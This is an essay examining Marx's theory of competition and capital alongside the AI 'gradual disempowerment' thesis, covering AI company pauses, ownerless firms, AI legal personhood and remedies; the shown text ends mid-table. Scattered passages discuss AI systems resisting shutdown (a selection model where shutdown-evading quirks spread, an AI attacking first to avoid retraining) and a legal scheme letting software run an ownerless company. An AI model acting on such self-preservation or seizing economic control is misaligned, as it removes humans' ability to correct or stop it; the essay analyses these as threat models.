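How much a pause shows about a company's freedom to stop depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both are moving at the same speed. A two-week pause would use up about a sixth of its lead, while a six-month pause would leave it three months behind. Only the longer pause would show that the company could stop when stopping threatened its position. OpenAI's two-week pause in August therefore proves little, and Anthropic's February policy makes a significant lead an explicit condition for stopping. A pause by a company that was already behind would be much stronger evidence that companies are free to stop.

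What the company gives up also matters. Withholding a model that misbehaves is like recalling a car with faulty brakes. A company would show more control over its course if it withheld a reliable model that customers wanted to buy, for example because it thought people needed time to adapt. The pottery owners could not show similar restraint before 1864, although it later turned out to cost them almost nothing.

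A company's reason for ending a pause can reveal as much as its reason for starting one. A company that resumes because a competitor has launched a better model, rather than because its safeguards are ready, has let the competitor set the timetable instead of keeping to its own standard. OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause concerns safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. In early October, less than three weeks after the incident, it was too soon to know how the pause would end. Outside evaluators working inside the company could help, since they would see whether training had stopped and what had changed before it restarted.

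A state passes the corresponding test if it keeps a limit in force when a rival state has none, as Britain did with factory hours. A government that limited AI would also have to apply the limit to its own military and intelligence agencies, which would have the strongest reasons to seek exceptions. It would need inspectors who understood the technology and did not depend on the companies for information. It would also need impartial courts, which Britain's factory inspectors did not have in Stockport.

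Even a long and costly pause might show only that the people running a company were free to pause. Executives decided on the pauses of 2026, and most investors in AI companies had no say. A shareholder who wanted OpenAI to stop for a year, or not to stop at all, could only try to persuade the people in charge or sell her shares if she found a buyer.

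## Whether capital needs human owners at all

If AI companies could pause in 2026 without consulting most of their shareholders, a business might be able to do without any human owners. Marx would have first asked whether it could do without workers, because he thought capital could not grow without them.

### Why Marx thought machines create no value

In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx gives the example of a machine that costs £1,000 and wears out in five years. Each year it transfers £200 of its value to the goods it helps to make, so over its lifetime it transfers only the £1,000 it cost.

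Suppose the factory also uses £300 of materials a year and pays £100 in wages, and that the workers' labour adds £200 of new value. The year's product is worth £700. The owner has spent £600, so he has £100 of surplus value. If a machine of the same price could also do the workers' jobs, the product would be worth £500, which is what the owner would have spent.

An owner who automated alone would still make a large profit, since he could sell at close to the £700 his rivals charged. Marx's claim is about owners as a class, whose profit "has to exist before it can be distributed". Once every factory had automated, the price would fall to £500 and there would be no profit to share.

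The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev challenged this kind of reasoning in an 1898 essay. He imagined an economy in which machines made everything, including more machines, and argued that it could still yield a profit. If 100 robots can replace the ones that wear out and build ten more in a year, their owner has gained 10 per cent without anyone working. A Marxist can answer that the ten robots are wealth but not value, a distinction Marx himself made. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes his remark that nature is as much a source of useful things as labour is. But the distinction is unlikely to matter to a shareholder who can exchange her extra robots for a house.

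Marxists also disagree about why machines create no value. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Cosmonaut, 2021), Ian Wright defends the claim by appealing to causal powers that only humans have. He argues that machines, unlike people, cannot in general act to change the level of profits. The 2023 reply objects that Marx never explained value by human creativity and that value is a specific economic concept.

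The two defences lead to different conclusions about an AI system that can do everything a worker can. Wright's view implies that such a system should create value, because it would have the powers that matter, though he denies that AI is close to having them. If value instead comes from the way people organise work and exchange its products, no improvement in the machine would enable it to create value. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (2026), Larry Lohmann reads AI as one more case of "dead" labour that needs "living" labour, and calls the promise of general AI through ever larger models false propaganda. If he is right, full automation will not arrive by that route, and owners will still need workers.

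### The end of capital, or a flaw in its definition

Marx came closest to imagining full automation in a notebook passage from February 1858, now known as *The Fragment on Machines*. *Marx against Marx* traces the name to a 1964 Italian translation. Marx describes a machine that has the skill, while the worker looks after it as "watchman and regulator". Output comes to depend far more on science and technology than on hours worked. Labour time then stops being a sensible measure of wealth, and "production based on exchange value breaks down." Because capital keeps reducing the labour that goods require while still using labour as its measure, Marx concludes that it "works towards its own dissolution".

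This would be bad for owners, but in the *Fragment* they lose to their workers, whom Marx expected to take over their own surplus labour. Everyone would then have more free time. He did not consider a factory that needed no watchman, or workers who lost their place in production before they had taken anything over.

Michael Heinrich argues in *The 'Fragment on Machines'* that Marx's passage rests on a misconception he later overcame in *Capital*. There, making goods with less labour is an ordinary way to increase surplus value, as in the example of the producer who doubles his output, so a fall in the labour needed for each article does not bring capitalism down. But Heinrich's correction applies to an economy that uses less and less labour per article, and does not cover the case where that amount reaches zero.

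By Marx's definitions, machines are capital only if their owners employ wage labour. If there were no wage workers, the owners would still have machines, and perhaps enormous wealth, but they would no longer be capitalists. Marx allows for this in the *Fragment*, where he says that machinery stays useful when it ceases to be capital.

That conclusion is consistent, but it leaves out competition, which matters most to owners. Marx also described capital as money laid out to get back more, and a company with no employees could do that indefinitely. Its rivals could still undersell it, and it would be under more pressure than a Victorian mill to keep running because, as Marx noted, an interruption costs an owner more when he has more tied up in machinery. The competition that takes away an owner's control would therefore survive the end of wage labour, even if we defined capital so that it had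 vanished. It seems better to say that full automation would end the relation between capitalists and workers but not the relation between competing owners.

### Writers who thought capital had escaped

Some writers on the edges of Marxism had already concluded that capital could escape human control. Jacques Camatte, a French communist who edited the journal *Invariance*, argued in *The Wandering of Humanity* (1973) that capital "has run away" and human beings no longer control it. In a companion chapter, *Growth of Productive Forces; Domestication of Human Beings*, he says Marx suggested that capital could escape the limits people set on it but did not see that it would. Marx had expected crises and an impoverished proletariat to stop it. In Camatte's view, capital absorbed the crises and gave workers enough security to keep them quiet.

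Camatte is unusually direct about the capitalist. Once nearly everyone works for a wage, he writes, classes disappear, and capital eliminates "the capitalist as a person" along with them. What remains are rival organisations, which he calls gangs. He saw three ways things could go, apart from the destruction of humanity:

- People become accessories of an automated system, though they keep "an executive role" in it.
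- People change into perfectly programmable beings, and automation becomes unnecessary.
- Capital supplies whatever people want, however strange, but enjoyment always lies in the future.

Camatte also thought that capital might one day give goods away, in a fixed quantity per person, and that this would be a stronger despotism than the present one. His third outcome and the free goods both resemble relative disempowerment. He offers little evidence for most of this. His claim about the capitalist now looks weakest, since founders who hold a majority of the votes control some of the largest companies in the world. He also conceded that capital still depended on human activity and creativity, which AI might eventually make unnecessary.

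Nick Land, a British philosopher later associated with the far right, identified capital with AI. In a 2014 conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, he said this identity was the only question that had guided his work for twenty years. "Teleological" here means that the two have the same end. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land, traces his picture of capital as an intelligence alien to humanity back to Kant, among others, and to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, from whom he took the idea of capital as a self-accelerating machine.

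In a 1993 essay, Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, interprets this as the belief that AI is reaching back through time to create the world it needs, where humans are more irrelevant than subordinate. Owners have no special place in that world, so an investor who funds a better machine is helping to build something that will not need her either.

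Part of this argument can be accepted without believing that causes run backwards in time. In a plainer version, markets reward whatever makes a business better at making money, and intelligence does, so investors will keep paying for more of it whether or not they like where it leads. This is compatible with everything Marx wrote about competition. But it does not show that capital has a goal of its own, because a process can keep moving in one direction without having a goal.

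### Whether a general AI would be a worker

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, is a more careful Marxist treatment. It examines the AI industry of the time, and its last main chapter considers how general AI would affect Marx's theory. In an interview in Justie's *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford said that Marx could treat machines as a supplement to human effort because he never encountered even an early computer. He thinks AI may remove the boundary between living labour and dead machinery.

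Marx defined labour power as the mental and physical capabilities that humans use to produce things. The book *Inhuman Power* questions why those capabilities have to be human. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, reports that it draws on animal studies and AlphaGo's 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol to dispute that only people are creative. Marx called money spent on machines constant capital, because its value only passes into the product, and money spent on wages variable capital, because workers add more value than they are paid. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the book, machines that could perceive and think would move from the first category to the second and could produce surplus value without people.

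Ability alone would probably not make an AI system a worker in Marx's sense, because Marx's spinner is also a free man who only hires himself out. A horse can work hard, but the farmer buys the whole animal, so it counts as equipment, like a plough. An AI system that a company owns is also equipment, however clever it is. To be a worker like the spinner, it would have to own itself, have nothing else to sell, and hire itself out for something it needed, such as computing power. Whether a machine can be a worker therefore depends partly on property law.

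If AI systems did become workers in this sense, Marx's capitalist would be safe for the moment, because he would have a new class to employ, probably cheaper and faster than the old one. *Inhuman Power* is bleaker, and Khreiche quotes its suggestion that general AI might leave humanity "as outdated hardware" for running capital. Dyer-Witheford describes capital gradually discarding its workforce, a reversal of the process that drove peasants off the land and into factories. He calls this capital's "autonomization from the human". He also says that a handful of giant companies direct this process almost entirely, but he does not explain in the interview when or how the owners of those companies would lose their place too. His account is persuasive about workers, but it leaves the same gap about owners that Kulveit and colleagues later left.

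### Corporations as slow AI

In December 2017, two science fiction writers reached a similar idea by starting instead from the warnings about AI then common in Silicon Valley, in which a machine with a harmless goal, such as picking strawberries, covers the earth with strawberry fields. Ted Chiang argued in an essay for BuzzFeed News that technology executives were describing their own companies. A start-up also pursues one goal with total focus and would like to destroy every competitor. He thought the machine and the start-up both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. The people inside a company have insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

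Charles Stross, speaking to a hackers' congress in Leipzig that month, called corporations "slow AI". A company may make cars or sell insurance, but it has to bring in money or a rival will take it over, so all companies end up with the same underlying goal. A company also continues as its staff and directors are replaced.

Capitalists remain in both writers' accounts. Chiang's executive grows rich by behaving like the machine he fears. Stross's corporation can replace any shareholder, but it pays whoever holds the shares. Comparing corporations to AI makes an ownerless business easier to imagine, because it shows that an organisation can pursue profit for a century without any one person wanting it to. But the comparison doesn't hold for a company made entirely of software, because it would have none of the people who can leak a corporation's documents, go on strike or vote a director out.

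### Whether an AI system can own anything

Economists sometimes assume, without explaining how, that AI systems will own capital. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) divides the economy's inputs into human labour, AI labour, human-owned capital and AI-owned capital, and measures the share of income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. In the paper's first model, that share depends only on four fixed numbers that describe how much each input contributes. If the four are equal, AI systems receive half of all income, even after their capital has grown a thousandfold. The choice of numbers therefore settles the outcome of a model that is supposed to illustrate a shift of power away from humans.

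In law, an AI system is a thing that somebody owns. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued from 2014 onwards that software could nevertheless get most of the benefits of legal personality by way of a limited liability company, or LLC. In the United States an LLC can own property, make contracts and sue, and its members are free to decide almost everything about how it operates. His scheme has four steps:

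1. A person sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers money and other assets to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves a company with no members.

The company, not the software, would own everything, and the software would decide what the company did. Under many state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. If it could not, two companies might each become the other's only member.

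Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that legislators wrote these statutes on the assumption that companies have members, and that courts would not read them as accidentally giving machines a kind of personhood. No reported decision seems to have tested this. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility more seriously and found it alarming, because a company that no human owns has nobody to imprison. He doubted that governments could prevent such companies, because states and countries compete for registration fees and a founder needs only one willing jurisdiction.

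Legislators have mostly rejected AI personhood. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a machine could not be the author of a copyrighted picture, partly because a work's copyright initially belongs to its author and a machine cannot own property.

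These laws do not clearly prevent Bayern's scheme, in which the legal person is a company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 came closer, because it would also have barred AI systems from managing companies. But a company could easily get around even that by keeping one human member and one human manager who signed whatever the software produced, in return for a small fee. Such a person could in principle change the operating agreement and take everything, so the arrangement would be riskier for the AI system than Bayern's. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the company from a normal small business.

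An AI system might also hold wealth without legal title to it. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and a program can store a key. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had asked for money on social media, and admirers then sent it tokens worth millions for a time. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet. If a program had held the only key, it would have owned itself in roughly the sense Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, at least until someone shut down the computer it ran on. It would also have had no legal recourse if someone stole the key.

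### The case for giving AI systems economic rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think governments should deliberately give advanced AI systems some of these rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they assume that some future systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Because humans could switch off or retrain such a system, it has a reason to attack first. Humans know this, so they have a reason to act before it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two delegating companies, except that the losing side may not survive.

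Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be harmed, of the kind some animals have, would do little to change this. They propose rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and each side would lose the gains from future trades if it attacked the other. They compare this to trade between countries that distrust each other but have too much to lose from a war.

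The proposal is meant mainly to keep humans safe, but it would cost some owners a great deal. An AI company now receives everything its systems earn. If a system could own its earnings and choose its customers, the company would lose an asset it had paid to build. Slave owners lost theirs in a similar way when Britain abolished slavery, though Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation. The new rights would also create the independent agents to which, Millidge argues, value leaks. Owners of AI companies would therefore have good reason to oppose the proposal.

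Human owners might gain from letting AI systems hold property. Those systems would benefit from courts that enforce contracts, so they might avoid confiscating human property because doing so would weaken the courts. But trade protects people only while they have something to sell. In principle, a worker could always do something useful for an AI system, even if the system were better at every job, because its own time would be worth more on other tasks. Yet her wage might not cover her food. A person who owned land or a data centre would be in a much stronger position, at least until she sold it. The proposal would therefore reproduce the class difference between human owners and workers, with both groups trading with AI systems.

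### Title, decision and consumption

An owner does three things that a business might need someone to do. She holds legal title to it, she makes the decisions or appoints the people who make them, and she spends the profits on herself.

The legal owner of capital need not profit from it personally. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German charitable foundation, holds about 94 per cent of the shares in the engineering company Bosch. The foundation is legally a limited company with shareholders of its own, but its charitable status bars them from taking profits. Its shares in Bosch carry no votes, and a separate trust company has about 93 per cent of the votes and hardly any shares. Bosch has over 400,000 employees and competes successfully with companies that have ordinary shareholders. The arrangement still requires people to sit on the boards of both bodies, and a court could remove them. A machine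 could become the legal owner only if legislators changed the law, which they could do quickly, or if judges accepted something like Bayern's scheme.

The main obstacle to letting AI make business decisions is its limited competence, and that obstacle is shrinking. Software already sets prices and buys stock. The law still requires many companies to have a human director, but it cannot easily ensure that the director exercises independent judgment.

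A machine may be unable to consume at all. An AI system can buy electricity and chips, but an economist would normally count these as costs rather than consumption. Whether it can buy something for its own benefit depends on whether it has interests, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

Capital may not need anyone to consume. The Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in 1905 that if machines replaced every worker except one, that worker could keep them all running, and production could go on expanding without a crisis as long as the machines made more machines in the right proportions. Other Marxists ridiculed him, since an economy that makes machines only to make more machines seems pointless. It is pointless from a human point of view, but the merchant Marx described was already trading only to get more money, not to consume.

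A business could therefore run without a human in any of the three positions, if the law allowed it and the software were good enough. Human owners are needed for the profits to be worth something to someone. That gives people a strong reason to keep owners of some kind, whether shareholders, foundations or the public. But lacking owners would not put a rival company at a disadvantage, and since it would pay no dividends, it could reinvest everything it earned.

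## Whether the disempowerment thesis is new

A business without human owners would go beyond anything Marx described, but the pressure that might produce one is familiar. Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Marx. Yet they explain why companies would hand their decisions to AI systems much as he explained the twelve-hour day, by saying that rivals will beat any company that refuses. A sceptic could therefore call the disempowerment thesis a radicalised version of Marx and argue as follows:

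1. Marx already held that competition compels owners, whatever they want.
2. The disempowerment thesis relies on the same compulsion to explain why owners would give up control.
3. AI only makes the compulsion stronger.
4. So the thesis claims nothing about owners that is new in kind.

Even people who worked on the thesis disagree about whether it is new. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), David Manheim wrote that critics could reasonably say the loss of control "isn't a new thing", because companies already ignore laws and a few people hold much of the power. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that he leans towards seeing it as a continuation of historical trends. He added that David Duvenaud, another co-author, would stress that things change once humans become redundant.

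### Where the sceptic's argument fails

Marx thought competition forces owners' decisions about how long to work their employees and how much profit to reinvest. Whenever competition ruined one owner, another took over the mill. He therefore supports the claim that competition takes choices away from every owner, but he gives no reason to think it could leave a business with no owner in charge.

Besides competition, the disempowerment thesis also relies on people no longer being needed. As Duvenaud put it in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Marx thought capital always needs workers as a class. He called the unemployed an industrial reserve army, which keeps wages down when trade is slack and goes back to work when trade recovers. Duvenaud is describing people whom nobody would rehire. He grants that in principle there is always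 some wage at which a person is worth hiring, but he thinks employing humans may become more trouble than it is worth, just as employers today would not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

This reasoning may extend to owners, even though nobody needed their labour. Duvenaud lists private property among the things that Western states allowed because they were good for growth. If an economy could grow just as fast without human owners, the state would have one less reason to protect their property. Marx made a similar argument in his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, where he wrote that property relations help production to develop until they begin to hold it back, and that a period of social revolution then begins. Unlike Duvenaud, he expected a human group, the workers, to take over the machines.

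The claim that AI only makes the compulsion stronger is partly right. Duvenaud calls the process "business as usual" in one sense, because economic and cultural forces already push people towards results that nobody would endorse. But he says AI will remove some of the safeguards against those forces as well as strengthen them.

Competitive pressure can have a new effect just by growing stronger. Suppose a company has £8 million a year left after its costs, and having people review its AI systems' decisions loses it £3 million of business. Its owner can afford the review if she cares about it. If her rivals speed up until the review would cost £12 million, she can't, even though only the amount has changed. Marx's mill owner faced the same kind of limit with the ten-hour day. The new part is that competition, which made mill owners replace weavers, could now make owners replace everyone who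 makes decisions, including themselves.

Manheim's comment also suggests an extreme definition of control, on which humanity has control if anything that everyone chose would happen. On a weaker definition, people have already lost control, because a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a particular company to switch off a data centre. An owner's inability to act alone is an old problem too, as the Staffordshire potters found. The disempowerment thesis would be new if it showed that people could not change course even if they all agreed.

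GideonF accepts a similar condition. In his post about AI systems that shut down when told to, he says that a world of fully automated companies could last indefinitely without counting as permanent disempowerment, as long as humans kept a veto and might one day use it together.

### Three things Marx did not expect

Marx thought one capitalist could replace another, but that only a human could fill the role, because someone with consciousness and will had to act for capital. AI systems might fill it instead. GideonF describes an earlier stage, in which the people who hold the off switch absorb the logic of their company or government until they are in effect its "tools". Marx said almost the same of the capitalist as personified capital, but he did not imagine that the company could do without the capitalist. Later writers such as Camatte did imagine capital without people, so the idea is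 new relative to Marx but not to all of his later readers. It also concerns control more than wealth, since a shareholder whose judgment nobody needs can still receive dividends.

AI systems might also have aims of their own. Marx's capital has no aims beyond those of the people who serve it, and the person who serves it best gets rich. An AI system with different aims could spend the wealth on those instead. This would be the biggest change for owners, but the idea comes from older worries about misaligned AI, and Kulveit and colleagues meant their argument to hold without it. Anyone who relies on it to show that the thesis is original has changed the thesis, and also faces Davidson's dilemma.

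GideonF suggests how competition itself could produce such aims. Systems that are indifferent to being shut down will have other goals, and some of those goals will happen to get in the way of a shutdown. Systems with such goals last longer, so their share grows. Suppose operators try to shut down a tenth of all systems in each round and replace the ones they remove with copies of the survivors. If 1 per cent of systems begin with a quirk that makes half of the attempts to shut them down fail, they become the majority after about 85 rounds, which is 85 years if a round lasts a year and seven years if it lasts a month. But developers choose which systems to copy, so they could stop the process by checking for the quirk, and they would have years or decades to notice it.

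The last difference is that owners might lose the ease that Marx saw in the propertied class. Duvenaud thinks that growth-oriented companies and governments might come to regard humans as "meddlesome parasites" who claim a large part of GDP and contribute nothing. AI systems or their allies might then argue that the same resources could support millions of more deserving digital minds, and that reserving those resources for people is speciesist. This argument would count more heavily against a billionaire than against a pensioner, because the billionaire uses or holds back more. The threat is speculative, since courts and governments would have to heed the argument. Still, Marx expected only workers to challenge the owners' property, and they would have taken it for the benefit of other people.

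Individual owners have always been insecure, but the idea that all of them could be is new. So is the idea that the role of owner might not need a human, at least compared with Marx. The sceptic is right that the pressure that would cause both changes is not new.

### Four economies compared

The theories differ more clearly on some economies than on others. In each of the four imaginary economies below, AI systems can do all the work and obey whoever operates them. Marx's readers disagree about whether class power or market pressure is fundamental, so the table shows the two readings separately.

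| | Class power (Marx) | Market pressure (Marx) | Disempowerment thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world monopoly | The owner rules everyone else | None | The owner can keep control, and other people lose influence |
| Rival planned economies without private owners | No owning class | None, unless military rivalry takes its place | Citizens lose influence, and their leaders may lose it too |
| Competing private firms | Surviving owners gain at the workers' expense | Owners grow richer but cannot choose freely | Workers lose influence, and owners then lose control of their firms |
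| Competing worker-owned firms | No separate class gains from automation | Members must automate as fast as their rivals | Members lose control of their firms, as shareholders would |

The theories nearly agree about the world monopoly. Nobody can undersell or invade its owner, so she can keep human managers, run her factories slowly or give everything away. Everyone else depends on her completely, but this is power concentration rather than the disempowerment of all humans. GideonF suggests that she might still hand power to AI systems because she has grown attached to them, thinks them worthier than any human to run the world, or trusts an AI successor more than her own heirs. Marx's theory does not cover these reasons, which have nothing to do with competition. But if she freely chooses her successor, she is exercising her control rather than losing it against her will.

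The clearest disagreement is about rival planned economies. If the coercive law of competition comes from firms underselling each other, it should vanish when states own everything and stop trading. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. The Marxist Tony Cliff had argued in 1948 that military competition forced the Soviet Union to accumulate as a capitalist company must, and he called the system state capitalism. A Marxist who accepts Cliff's view can predict the same pressure as Kulveit and colleagues, who already treat rivalry between states as a separate cause. Soviet history supports their claim about the pressure, but it does not show leaders losing control, since the Politburo could still decide what to build.

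The sceptic's case is strongest for competing private firms. Because their AI systems obey, the owners could slow down if they all agreed, as the potters could have. GideonF thinks they might never agree, because they face a prisoner's dilemma like that of the two delegating companies, and an owner who beat the others could still use her own veto afterwards. He also thinks a veto can become less useful over time. If people have relied on automated companies for decades and no alternatives remain, switching the companies off could cut off food and medicine, so nobody would dare. Marx would have recognised the conflict between the owners, but he did not consider that they might resolve it and then find it too dangerous to act.

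Worker-owned firms illustrate the difference between Marx's two ideas. Suppose a cooperative pays each of its 100 members £30,000 a year, and AI systems can do all their work for £1 million a year. Replacing the £3 million wage bill with the AI systems saves £2 million, so each member can receive £20,000 a year without working. In an ordinary company, the shareholders would get that £2 million and the workers nothing, as class analysis predicts. But if rival cooperatives also automate and cut their prices, the £2 million goes to customers, and the members are left with only the ordinary return on their capital.

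Rosa Luxemburg argued in *Reform or Revolution* (1899) that competition forces the members of a cooperative to act as capitalist employers towards themselves, so cooperatives usually either become ordinary companies or dissolve. She was too pessimistic, since some have lasted for generations. The Mondragon group in the Basque Country dates from the 1950s, but its appliance maker Fagor failed in 2013 after the other cooperatives stopped lending it money. The group then found new jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's worker-owners, which ordinary shareholders would not have done. Common ownership reduced the harm to members but did not protect the firm from competition. If a cooperative had to compete with AI-run firms, its members' votes on management might also put it at as great a disadvantage as a shareholder's reviews would.

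### Who loses first

A class analyst can accept all this and still object to how safety researchers describe it. Workers would lose their wages years or decades before owners lost anything, and owners would gain in the meantime. On this view, researchers who say that "humanity" loses influence are treating a conflict between workers and owners as a shared misfortune.

Figures for humans as a group can hide large losses among workers. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles output to 200, with owners receiving 150, workers 10 and AI systems 40. Human income has risen from 100 to 160, and the human share of the total has fallen from 100 per cent to 80, but workers have lost five sixths of their income. Kulveit and colleagues would like governments to track the AI share of GDP, but this would not show the workers' loss either unless the human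 share were also divided between owners and workers. Davidson made the distinction briefly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he wrote that "(a small fraction of) humans" would go on owning capital.

Critics of existential-risk talk have complained for years that it passes over the companies already exploiting workers and concentrating power. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this complaint in March 2023 about an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI models, and said the letter dwelt instead on imagined future minds. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar remark from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, even though he warns that AI could wipe people out. Hinton expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, and says "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist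 system".

Labour process theory, a Marxist approach to how employers organise work, explains why workers would be disempowered first. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) argues that employers have long used machines to capture what skilled workers know and so depend on them less. It dismisses the idea that AI will work while people enjoy their leisure as a fantasy, and expects people to keep working, using AI as they now use computers. Class analysts can therefore expect workers to lose power even without full automation.

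The lawyer Matthew Butterick makes the most detailed case in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He has an interest in the matter, since he represents plaintiffs who are suing AI companies. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks AI could do lasting political damage while working exactly as intended. Unlike them, he says its purpose is to concentrate capital by replacing labour. He sees AI as amplifying old trends.

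One of his examples, taken from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is a mechanical tomato harvester from the University of California. The machine was too expensive for small growers and eliminated some 32,000 jobs. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, so around 85 per cent of the owners dropped out along with the workers. But growers who gave up tomatoes could plant something else or sell their land, while pickers who lost their jobs had only their labour to sell.

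Butterick expects AI to affect most owners in the same way. A company that replaces its skilled staff with an AI product saves money at first, but competitors can buy the same product, and so can newcomers without its overheads. What it sells becomes easy to copy and its market value falls. Butterick calls the initial saving a "poisoned chalice". He imagines start-ups that sell legal AI to large law firms. If they succeed, the companies that supply their models can sell to the law firms directly, and the law firms may merge until only a handful remain. This is the centralisation Marx described, with the AI companies as the last remaining capitalists. Butterick may underrate what a law firm has besides written work, such as its clients' trust and the rules that keep outsiders from sharing its fees, though he does mention the rules.

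Butterick's account ends with AI companies giving cheap or free goods, perhaps including food and health care, to people who can no longer earn. The American government cannot stop someone's unemployment payments because he has criticised it, but a company could withdraw its benefits under a private contract. Butterick thinks citizens would come to side with the companies against the state. If so, AI would empower the owners of those companies, giving them more power over the rules than any mill owner had.

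Safety writers mostly do not deny that workers would lose out before owners of capital. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports estimates that the economy could grow by over 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 to 40 per cent of valuable tasks, and says this growth might mainly benefit owners of capital while wages fall below subsistence. Duvenaud expects governments to have AI systems that follow any order, and everyone else to have restricted versions that would refuse to help organise a really effective protest. GideonF's list of pathways begins with power passing to a few people.

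They answer that the first to lose need not be the only ones. At a later stage of the example, output reaches 2,000, of which owners receive 300, workers 10 and AI systems 1,690. The owners' income has doubled since the previous stage, but their share of output has fallen from 75 per cent to 15. Someone who stopped at the earlier stage would have called them the winners. In GideonF's version, the few who gain power either hand it to AI systems or lose to organisations that have no humans to consult.

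The two sides dispute whether there is a later stage, and the early losses cannot settle it. Some writers who take AI risk seriously expect the owners to remain dominant. Astral Codex Ten quotes L Rudolf L's picture of a much richer, more unequal and completely static version of Norway. It also discusses the possibility that a few immortal trillionaires would own most of the universe, in which case their fortunes would never pass to heirs who could squander them.

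Jedlička attributes the thesis's neglect of social conflict to its theory of society. Kulveit and colleagues describe society as a set of systems that affect one another, an approach sociologists have criticised for the same neglect since the 1950s. This diagnosis seems fair, and it points to a practical weakness in the thesis. Restraint is easiest early on, before companies and governments depend on AI, but at that stage the people with the most power to slow AI down are making money from it. Appealing to humanity's common interest means asking them to give up profits they are sure of to avoid a later loss that may not happen. Butterick is more hopeful about this early stage because, for now, AI companies need the public more than the public needs them.

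### What each remedy leaves out

Marxists would put the machines under common ownership, while safety researchers mostly want to restrain competition or keep human influence over AI systems.

O'Neill and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, are post-growth economists. They think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth, and they argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI devoted to it too. They would turn the leading AI companies into non-profit bodies under collective ownership. Because AI affects everyone, not only the companies' employees, they also see a strong argument for national ownership, or for an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

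Common ownership would address the first loss, because people would receive income from the machines that replaced them. But commonly owned bodies could still compete. O'Neill and colleagues expect democratic and non-profit ownership to ease the race between AI companies, but OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give. A single international body would have no rivals, but whoever ran it would be in the monopolist's position. People would then need a way to dismiss its managers without relying on the managers' own AI systems.

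Norway shows that public ownership of a huge source of income can coexist with democracy. Its oil fund holds more than $2 trillion for its citizens. Butterick notes that, despite fifty years of careful preparation, even Norway has had trouble with lax public spending and with young people dropping out of school. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state to correct the economy makes people more dependent on the state continuing to serve them.

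Restraining competition would help owners most directly. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on the energy that data centres use, or on the computing power available for AI. If a cap held every company back equally, an owner could keep humans in charge without being ruined by competitors. Workers would gain time, but the same people would still own the machines, and a cap might protect established companies from newcomers. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) reads Camatte as saying that any measure is futile unless it changes the logic of accumulation. The Factory Acts are evidence against that claim, because the shorter working day lasted even though owners went on accumulating after 1850.

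To preserve human influence over AI systems, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for important decisions and giving everyone an AI delegate to speak for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies run by AI systems, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that the remedies will be political, since humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. This assumes that the vote will keep its force when governments no longer need the voters, which the disempowerment thesis denies.

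Commenters on Mowshowitz's post discussed whether giving each person a loyal AI representative would be enough, and one pointed out that Kulveit and colleagues think it would not. Even if it kept humans in charge, it would not reduce the inequality between them. A poor woman's representative might be as loyal as a billionaire's, but it could use only as much computing power as she could pay for. Small shareholders would also remain at a disadvantage. Beren Millidge writes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that a saver who invests through a pension fund has no control over the companies her money ultimately goes to, and better oversight inside those companies would not give her any.

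| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Loss it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership of the machines | Workers' loss of income | Loss of control to rival states or firms, or to AI managers nobody can follow |
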